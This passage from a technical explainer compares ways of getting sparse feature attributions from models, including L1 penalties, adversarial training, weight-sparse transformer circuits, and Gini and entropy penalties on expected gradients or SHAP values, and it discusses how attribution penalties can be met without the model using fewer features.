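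The corner at zero remains, however, and for a convex $g$ it still produces exact zeros in the best solution. A feature's weight is zero if

$$\frac{\big|\mathbb{E}[g'\,y x_i]\big|}{\mathbb{E}[g']} \le \varepsilon$$

The left-hand side measures the feature's association with the label, giving more weight to examples the model predicts poorly. So $\varepsilon$ acts as a threshold, like $\lambda$ in the lasso, and its effect also depends on the features' units.

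Chalasani and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 describes how gradient descent treats weak features on the way to a solution. They define the strength of a feature as $a_i = \mathbb{E}(x_i y)$, after centring it so that its averages in the two classes are equal and opposite. For a convex loss and a feature that is independent of the others within each class, the expected change $\bar\Delta_i$ in a non-zero weight during one step of size 1 satisfies

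$$\mathrm{sign}(w_i)\,\bar\Delta_i \le \overline{g'}\,\big(\mathrm{sign}(w_i)\,a_i - \varepsilon\big)$$

Here $\overline{g'}$ is the average slope, and the left-hand side is positive when the weight grows in size. If $\varepsilon$ is larger than the feature's strength, the weight shrinks on average. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the weight of a noise feature of strength 0.03 shrinks at a rate of at least $0.07\,\overline{g'}$, or at least $0.13\,\overline{g'}$ if the weight has the wrong sign. The weight of a feature of strength 0.3 grows while it is small. These changes are fastest early in training, when errors are common and $\overline{g'}$ is large.

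The theorem also covers groups of features that depend on one another but not on the rest. For such a group, it describes only the weighted average, so a weak feature could keep its weight while others in the group shrink. The theorem applies to single steps and doesn't establish where training ends. As in ordinary training, a weak feature's weight doesn't stay at exactly zero, but with the penalty the next steps push it back towards zero, so plain gradient descent keeps it close.

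### L1 against adversarial training

Chalasani and colleagues tested both methods on five data sets. They used logistic regression for two tabular sets, one of mushrooms and one of emails (Spambase), and convolutional networks for three image sets. For each data set, they trained an ordinary model, one with an L1 penalty and one with adversarial training, and computed the average Gini index of each model's IG attributions. The table gives the changes from the ordinary model.

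| Data set | Gini rise, adversarial | Gini rise, L1 | Accuracy drop, adversarial | Accuracy drop, L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 0.008 | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.57% | 1.51% |
| Mushroom | 0.06 | 0.06 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Spambase | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.9% | 0.1% |

For the two logistic regressions, L1 does about as well as adversarial training. It is arguably better on Spambase, where it gives most of the sparsity that adversarial training does with a ninth of the accuracy loss. For the image networks, adversarial training raises the Gini index between about four and fifteen times as much as L1 does. It also raises the index more for DeepSHAP attributions, by 0.06 compared with 0.007 for L1 on MNIST, and by 0.08 compared with 0.003 on Fashion-MNIST.

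Sparse weights give sparse attributions in logistic regression because each weight applies to a single feature. In a deep network, each weight applies to a connection between units, so sparse weights need not make the attributions sparse. These networks are also convolutional and share their first-layer weights across pixels, so even a group lasso on that layer cannot remove one pixel's influence while keeping that of its neighbours.

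Adversarial training acts on the inputs themselves, however many layers follow. For a small $\varepsilon$, shifting feature $i$ changes the loss by about $\delta_i$ times its derivative, and the worst shift gives

$$\max_\delta \mathcal{L}(x + \delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + \varepsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Adversarial training approximately adds an L1 penalty on the gradient of the loss, with one term per input feature, so it is closely related to penalising the attributions. For one-layer models with a convex loss, Chalasani and colleagues prove that the adversarial loss exactly equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty on IG values. The penalty is the sum of the absolute IG values for the change in loss between $x$ and another point, maximised over all points within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ in every feature. Their proof doesn't cover deep networks,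 and the approximation is rough for their MNIST network, where $\varepsilon$ was 30% of the range from black to white.

The comparison does not control for training length or computation per step. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training ran for 100,000 steps and the other two methods for 25,000. Each adversarial step also included a search for the worst shift, which took 40 smaller steps on MNIST. Longer training might have changed the attributions by itself, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because adversarial training also did much better on CIFAR-10, where all the networks trained for 70,000 steps.

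The accuracy losses in the table also differ. On MNIST, the L1 model lost only half as much accuracy as the adversarially trained one, so a stronger penalty might have made it sparser. Chalasani and colleagues partly address this by plotting sparsity against accuracy for a range of $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ on four of the data sets. Adversarial training had the better trade-off on all four, most clearly for images.

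More importantly, the experiments didn't test a penalty on input features in a deep network for tabular data, where the group lasso or LassoNet could remove columns. The results show that L1 on the weights is a poor way to get concentrated saliency maps from image networks, but not that adversarial training would beat LassoNet on a lender's tabular data.

Chalasani and colleagues describe training with standard optimisers and no proximal step, so their L1 models may also have had few weights that were exactly zero. This has little effect on the Gini index, but it matters more to a lender who wants to tell applicants that the model ignores a feature. Adversarial training of a deep network can't support that claim either, because although it makes most attributions small for typical inputs, any feature with a path to the output can still get a large attribution for an unusual applicant.

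### Capping the weights of a language model

Researchers have since taken weight sparsity much further in transformers, the networks behind today's language models, though they wanted a different kind of explanation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training, and the sparsest models ended with about one non-zero weight in 1,000.

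Such a cap is an L0 constraint, as in best subset selection, except that training keeps the largest weights instead of searching all combinations. Gao and colleagues also tried a smooth approximation to an L0 penalty, which gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

These models don't give short lists of important inputs. A transformer applies the same weights to every token (a word or piece of text) wherever it appears, so a zero weight can't remove the effect of one position in a prompt, or of one pixel in a convolutional network. A Shapley explanation of a 200-token prompt could still have 200 non-zero entries. Gao and colleagues instead explain a behaviour by finding a circuit, a small set of units inside the model and the non-zero weights that connect them.

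"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" reports experiments on 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two continuations. For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest set of units, called a circuit, that could still do the task with every other unit held at its average value. When a sparse and a dense model had the same overall loss on the training text, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Removing a circuit's units from the full model badly damaged its performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

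One task is to close a Python string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 units and 9 connections. An early layer computes two values. The first is positive at any opening quotation mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later layer uses the first value to locate the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. An input attribution could show that the opening mark mattered, but not how the model used it.

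Researchers can also use a circuit to predict a model's mistakes. In another task, the model calculates how many brackets to close by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average, and the full model did fail on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way.

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors work best on dense matrices. At a fixed total size, a tighter cap on non-zero weights makes circuits smaller but the model less capable. Larger models improve both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, still lists the scaling problem and the extra computation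 as limits of the method.

Even in a sparse model, most weights have no simple description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, had a language model write a short rule for when a given weight matters. They then tested on new text whether keeping the weight only where the rule applied restored at least 75% of the performance lost by removing it entirely. They also checked that keeping the weight only where the rule didn't apply restored little. Rules passed reliably for 15% of the non-zero weights in Gao and colleagues' model. The fairest comparison, between a sparse and a dense model with the same design and training text, gave shares of 9.6% and 1.5% respectively.

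Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each weight matrix of an existing dense model by a product of two sparse matrices, $W \approx AB$, instead of training a sparse model from scratch. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that depends on a few inputs and affects a few outputs. They replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices of the language model GPT-2 Small, then adjusted the non-zero values with further training.

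| | Sparse factors of GPT-2 Small | Sparse training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero weights | 26.77 million | 26.77 million |
| Training text | 20.6 million tokens | 2.884 billion tokens |
| Loss on new text | 3.44 | 3.45 |

The factors matched sparse training while using less than 1% of the text, and their circuits worked on all four test tasks. For the model trained from scratch, removing the circuit did almost no damage on two of the tasks, so the search hadn't found units that the model relied on. This comparison used less sparsity than Gao and colleagues did, with only about 68% of the weights at zero, compared with 99.9% in their sparsest models. The adjusted factors form a new model, so a circuit found in them explains GPT-2 Small only where the two models behave alike.

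## Penalising the attributions themselves during training

A developer who wants sparse attributions from a deep network doesn't have to rely on sparse weights to produce them. Training can compute the attributions at every step and penalise them directly. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Explainable Models Using Attribution Priors*, the first version of the paper that introduced expected gradients, write the objective as

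$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\Omega\big(\Phi(\theta, X)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction loss and $\Phi(\theta, X)$ contains the attributions for the training examples. The function $\Omega$ maps those attributions to a single number, the attribution penalty. For sparse explanations, $\Omega$ should be low when a few features have most of the total attribution. This penalty changes the model, unlike an L1 penalty inside LIME or KernelSHAP, which changes only the explanation.

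### From gradients to expected gradients

Jeffares, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TANGOS*, trace the idea of penalising attributions to 1992, when Drucker and Le Cun penalised the size of a network's input gradients to make it less sensitive to small changes in the input. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used gradient penalties to control which features a network relies on. An expert marks the features that should not matter for each training example, and training penalises the model's gradients with respect to those features. On several data sets, the resulting models did much better than ordinary ones when test conditions differed from training conditions.

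Marking features takes a lot of work, and often nobody knows which ones should matter. Ross, Lage and Doshi-Velez therefore proposed a "neural lasso" later in 2017, which puts an L1 penalty on all the gradients. The penalty is meant to leave only a few features per example, though these can differ from one example to the next.

Gradient penalties share the saturation problem of gradients. If the score levels off above a certain income, the penalty doesn't register how much the model relies on income for anyone above that level. Erion and colleagues penalise expected gradients instead. Each training step then has four parts:

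1. Draw a batch of training examples and update the weights to reduce the prediction loss.
2. Pair each example with another one from the same batch, which serves as its baseline.
3. Pick a random point on the line between the two, compute the gradient there and multiply it by the difference between the example and its baseline.
4. Compute $\Omega$ from these attributions and update the weights to reduce it.

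The last update requires the derivative of a gradient with respect to the weights, which software gets by running backpropagation twice.

Explaining one prediction reliably takes 100 to 200 baselines, but Erion and colleagues report that a single baseline per example, with one extra gradient call per step, is enough for training. They argue that the errors average out over many steps, as they do when training estimates the loss from small batches.

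A linear model shows why using a single baseline per example can work. With standard normal features, the average absolute attribution is $0.80|\beta_i|$ with exact expected gradients and $1.13|\beta_i|$ with a single baseline. The noise inflates every feature's average by the same factor, so the Gini index doesn't change. In a network with interactions, the inflation can differ between features, and training then minimises a somewhat different penalty from the intended one.

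### Replacing L1 with the Gini index

Erion and colleagues avoid using L1 on weights or gradients partly because a feature with small first-layer weights or small gradients can still have a large effect on the prediction, for example if the weights in later layers are large. Attributions depend only on the function the network computes, so rescaling the weights between layers doesn't change them.

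The other reason is that L1 can give a lower penalty to a model that uses more features. A weight of $w$ on one feature has a larger penalty than weights of $w/(2p)$ on each of $p$ features. With $w = 2$ and $p = 100$, the penalties are 2 and 1. This example slightly overstates the problem, because the second model has half the total weight and would usually make different predictions. With equal totals, the penalties would be equal.

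An L1 penalty on attributions also doesn't favour a concentrated explanation over an even one with the same total. Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions for a given prediction, so (10, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2, 2) both have an L1 penalty of 10. The penalty can still remove features that contribute little to accuracy, as in the lasso.

The Gini index does, at 0.8 for the first vector and 0 for the second. Erion and colleagues apply it to global attributions. Let $\bar\phi_i$ be the average absolute attribution of feature $i$ over the training examples. The penalty is

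$$\Omega_{\text{sparse}} = -\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p}|\bar\phi_i - \bar\phi_j|}{p\sum_{i=1}^{p}\bar\phi_i} = -2G$$

For global attributions of (8, 2, 0, 0, 0), the differences over all ordered pairs sum to 72. Dividing by 5 × 10 gives 1.44, which is twice the index, 0.72.

Differentiating the formula shows how it concentrates the attributions. Rank the features from the smallest global attribution to the largest. The penalty favours increasing the attribution with rank $r$ if

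$$\frac{2r - p - 1}{p} > G$$

and decreasing it otherwise. With 100 features and an index of 0.5, the penalty favours the top 25 features at the expense of the other 75. At an index of 0.9, it favours only the top five. An L1 penalty, by contrast, shrinks every feature, including the most important one.

A model also can't reduce the Gini penalty by shrinking all its attributions by the same factor, because the index ignores scale. For a different penalty, which makes neighbouring pixels' attributions more alike, Erion and colleagues first divided the attributions by their standard deviation so that the network couldn't reduce the penalty just by scaling them down.

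### Predicting ten-year survival

Erion and colleagues tested the Gini penalty on a US health survey of 13,000 people. The task was to predict who would still be alive ten years later, using 36 variables such as age, vital signs and laboratory results, which became 119 columns after encoding. To imitate a study with little data, they trained each network on 100 people, tuned it on another 100, and repeated this for 200 random samples.

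The table compares the Gini penalty on expected gradients with each alternative. The $t$ statistic is the Gini penalty's average lead over each alternative divided by the standard error of that lead. Sparse group lasso combines the group lasso with an ordinary L1 penalty.

| Alternative | $t$ for AUROC | $t$ for sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| L1 on all weights | 4.3 | 16.0 |
| L1 on first-layer weights | 5.2 | 25.7 |
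| Sparse group lasso, all layers | 5.5 | 14.7 |
| Sparse group lasso, first layer | 8.1 | 31.5 |
| L1 on expected gradients | 11.5 | 34.0 |
| Gini penalty on gradients | 15.1 | 12.6 |
| L1 on gradients | 18.3 | 40.0 |
| No penalty | 22.2 | 45.8 |

The Gini penalty on expected gradients did better in every comparison, with p-values below 0.0001. Its AUROC lead over L1 on all weights was consistent but modest. A $t$ of 4.3 over 200 samples means an average lead of 0.3 standard deviations, so if the leads were roughly normal, the Gini penalty had the higher AUROC in about 62% of the samples. For sparsity, the same estimate gives about 87%. Combining the Gini penalty with an L1 penalty on the attributions did not significantly change AUROC or sparsity.

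The comparison also suggests that penalising attributions isn't an advantage by itself. Relative to the noise, L1 on expected gradients fell further behind in AUROC than L1 on the weights did. The Gini penalty on plain gradients also did badly, so the improvement came from combining the Gini index with expected gradients.

The sparsity results are weaker evidence than the AUROC results, because Erion and colleagues measured sparsity with the Gini index of expected gradients, and only their own method was trained to increase that index. They also trained the sparse group lasso by ordinary gradient descent, without the proximal steps that produce exact zeros, and didn't compare their method with LassoNet.

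However, the choice of $\lambda$ doesn't fully explain the gap in sparsity. The 2019 version also reports training on 7,500 people, with 130 penalty strengths for each method. Every method could reach an AUROC of 0.85, but at that level the Gini penalty gave much sparser attributions. The selected model gave little weight to any feature outside its top six.

### Shapley values inside the network

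Exact Shapley values of an ordinary network take far too much computation to penalise at every training step. In the Shapley Explanation Networks of Wang and colleagues, the small modules compute Shapley values as part of making the prediction. For a module $f$ with two inputs, the first value is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[f(x_1, x'_2) - f(x'_1, x'_2)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(x_1, x_2) - f(x'_1, x_2)\big]$$

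The module evaluates $f$ four times, once for each combination of present and absent inputs, and returns $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ instead of a single output. In a shallow network, summing each feature's values across modules gives the model's exact Shapley values, because the Shapley values of a sum of functions are the sums of the functions' Shapley values. The prediction is the sum of these values over all features.

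A deep version feeds the values from one layer into the modules of the next. Its explanation still satisfies completeness but only approximates the Shapley values. In both versions, the explanation is an output of the network, so training can apply an L1 penalty to it without differentiating a gradient. The networks take about four times as much computation as ordinary ones with a similar number of weights.

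Wang and colleagues trained deep versions with and without the L1 penalty on two small data sets and averaged the results over 50 runs.

| | Breast cancer (30 features) | Yeast (8 features) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity, no penalty | 0.209 | 0.003 |
| Sparsity, L1 | 0.841 | 0.004 |
| Accuracy, no penalty | 0.960 | 0.587 |
| Accuracy, L1 | 0.960 | 0.592 |

If sparsity here is the share of values at or near zero, the average explanation for breast cancer shrank from about 24 features to about five with no loss of accuracy. On Yeast, almost every feature stayed in the explanation. This may be because the eight Yeast features overlap less, so the model can't drop any without losing much accuracy, while many of the breast cancer features are redundant.

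### Penalties on single predictions and hidden units

The Gini penalty acts on averages over all the examples, so it favours a model that relies on the same few features for everyone. *SHAP-Guided Regularization in Machine Learning Models* (2025) instead penalises the entropy of each prediction's SHAP values. With $q_i$ for feature $i$'s share of the total absolute attribution, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i q_i \ln q_i$$

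The entropy is 0.50 for the attributions (8, 2, 0, 0, 0) and 1.61 for (2, 2, 2, 2, 2). A low entropy gives each applicant a short explanation, but the features in it can differ between applicants, as with the neural lasso.

The paper adds a stability penalty on the differences between examples' attributions. This is harder to justify, because applicants with different incomes ought to get different attributions for income. In a linear model, two applicants' attributions for income differ by the coefficient times the difference in their incomes, so training can reduce the penalty only by shrinking the coefficients.

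A developer can also use the entropy to make explanations denser. *Privacy-Preserving Explainable AIoT Application via SHAP Entropy Regularization* (2025) does this for forecasts of household energy use, because concentrated explanations could reveal private information. The method penalises explanations whose entropy is too far from a chosen level.

Jeffares and colleagues penalise the attributions of hidden units instead of those of the network's output. One term sums the absolute gradients of each unit with respect to the inputs, and another penalises overlap between the features that different units use. They aim to improve prediction on tabular data, and the method doesn't necessarily shorten explanations. If 50 units each depend on two features and no two units share a feature, every unit's attributions are sparse but the network still uses 100 features.

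### The cost of good attributions during training

Attribution penalties have to be computed at every training step, which can be slow. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) cites earlier work in which penalising IG made training thirty times slower. Using expected gradients with a single baseline avoids most of that slowdown, but the resulting attributions no longer satisfy completeness.

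Hesse and colleagues' solution is to remove the biases from the network. Multiplying the input of a ReLU network without biases by a positive number multiplies every unit's total by the same number, so no unit switches on or off. The gradient is therefore constant along the line from zero to the input, and IG with a baseline of zero needs only one gradient:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

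The earlier two-unit network has no biases, so we can use it as an example. For the input (2, 1, 1), the gradient is (2.0, 0.6, −0.4). Multiplying each entry by its input gives attributions of (4.0, 0.6, −0.4), which sum to the prediction of 4.2. Hesse and colleagues call this method X-Gradient.

Removing the biases reduced accuracy on ImageNet only slightly. The share of images with the correct label among the network's top five predictions fell from 79.2% to 78.5% for AlexNet, from 90.4% to 90.3% for VGG16 and from 92.6% to 91.1% for ResNet-50.

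Hesse and colleagues also repeated the survival experiment with the same Gini penalty. X-Gradient led to a higher AUROC than expected gradients did with one baseline. Expected gradients needed about 32 baselines to match it, and did slightly better with more. So one baseline is enough to influence training, but not to get the full benefit of the penalty.

On a much larger task, training ResNet-50 on ImageNet, expected gradients with 32 baselines took 1.12 seconds per step and used 14.6 GB of memory. X-Gradient was about 130 times faster, at 0.0086 seconds per step, and used 4.2 GB. For a lender's small network on tabular data, either method may be fast enough.

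X-Gradient's main limitation is that the baseline is always zero. With standardised features, zero represents an average applicant, which is a sensible reference. With unstandardised yes-or-no features, everyone coded as 0 gets zero attribution for that feature, even if being coded as 0 lowered their score. The network also has to output zero when every input is zero.

### Looking sparse while using the same features

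An attribution penalty rewards sparse attributions, whether they come from the model using fewer features or from changes in its behaviour at inputs that only the attribution method evaluates.

In the guarantor model, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed IG from (0, ½, ½) to (0, 0.1, 0.9) without changing any real applicant's prediction. This also raises the Gini index from 0.33 to 0.60, so training could improve this applicant's sparsity score without changing which features the model uses. The interventional Shapley values would stay at (0, ½, ½), because the hybrids used to compute them contain only 0s and 1s.

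Gradient penalties are even easier to satisfy this way. Suppose a model passes income through a sigmoid, and every applicant's income is one unit above or below the midpoint. If the sigmoid has a steepness of 2, the gradient for each applicant is 0.21 and the two groups' scores differ by 0.76. Raising the steepness to 10 reduces the gradient to 0.0005 but increases the difference to 1.00. The penalty almost disappears even though the model relies more on income.

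A zero attribution for one input doesn't imply that the prediction is insensitive to that feature. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a general version of this problem for methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as IG and the Shapley value. For example, suppose a score depends on loan size as $4x(1-x)$, with a baseline of 0. A loan of size 1 gets zero attribution because the score is the same at 0 and 1, but reducing the loan to 0.9 raises the score by 0.36.

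A feature must be unused if its attribution is zero for every input and every baseline. When an input and a baseline differ only in that feature, completeness means the feature's attribution equals the whole difference in the prediction, so a zero means that changing the feature had no effect. But training only computes attributions for a limited number of examples and baselines, and it makes most of them small, not exactly zero.

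Linear models leave less room for this kind of evasion. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) studies scores computed linearly from a network's internal activations, where a direction in the activations represents a concept. It proves that several penalties on squared attributions reach zero exactly when the score doesn't depend on the concept. Some other training methods still fail. For example, shifting all the activations by the same amount along that direction doesn't change the best weights if the model has a free bias, because the bias can absorb the shift. Adding random noise along the direction works, because with squared-error loss it is equivalent to a ridge penalty on the score's dependence on the concept.

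One way to check a nonlinear model is to explain it with a method that training didn't penalise. Erion and colleagues did this for VGG16 after training it further on ImageNet with the penalty that encourages smoother maps. The network's maps also looked clearer with IG, plain gradients and gradients multiplied by the input, so it hadn't merely adapted to expected gradients. However, they compared smoothness by eye and didn't test sparsity, and the methods all use gradients, so they could all fail in the same way. The network's accuracy fell from 70.9% to 69.9% after one pass through the training data.

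Tests of predictions are more convincing because they don't depend on any attribution method. Erion and colleagues replaced 10% of the pixels in MNIST digits with random black or white ones. A network trained with the same smoothness penalty kept its accuracy above 90%, while the ordinary network's accuracy fell below 50%, so the penalty had clearly changed how the network responded to its inputs. The higher AUROC in the survival experiment is similar evidence for the Gini penalty, but it doesn't show how many features the model stopped using.

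Wang and colleagues came closer to testing sparsity itself. They found that they could delete most of the Shapley values inside their MNIST networks, starting with the smallest, with almost no loss of accuracy, especially after training with the L1 penalty. But deleting a pixel's Shapley value doesn't remove all of that pixel's influence. In a module with two inputs, $\phi_2$ also depends on $x_1$, so the first pixel can still affect the prediction through the second pixel's Shapley value.

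A developer can test a finished model by fixing the low-attribution features at their means and measuring its accuracy again on validation data. If accuracy drops, the model was relying on features that were left out of its explanations. If it doesn't, the developer can set those features' first-layer weights to zero. When the features are standardised, this has the same effect as fixing them at their means. Their small attributions then become exactly zero.
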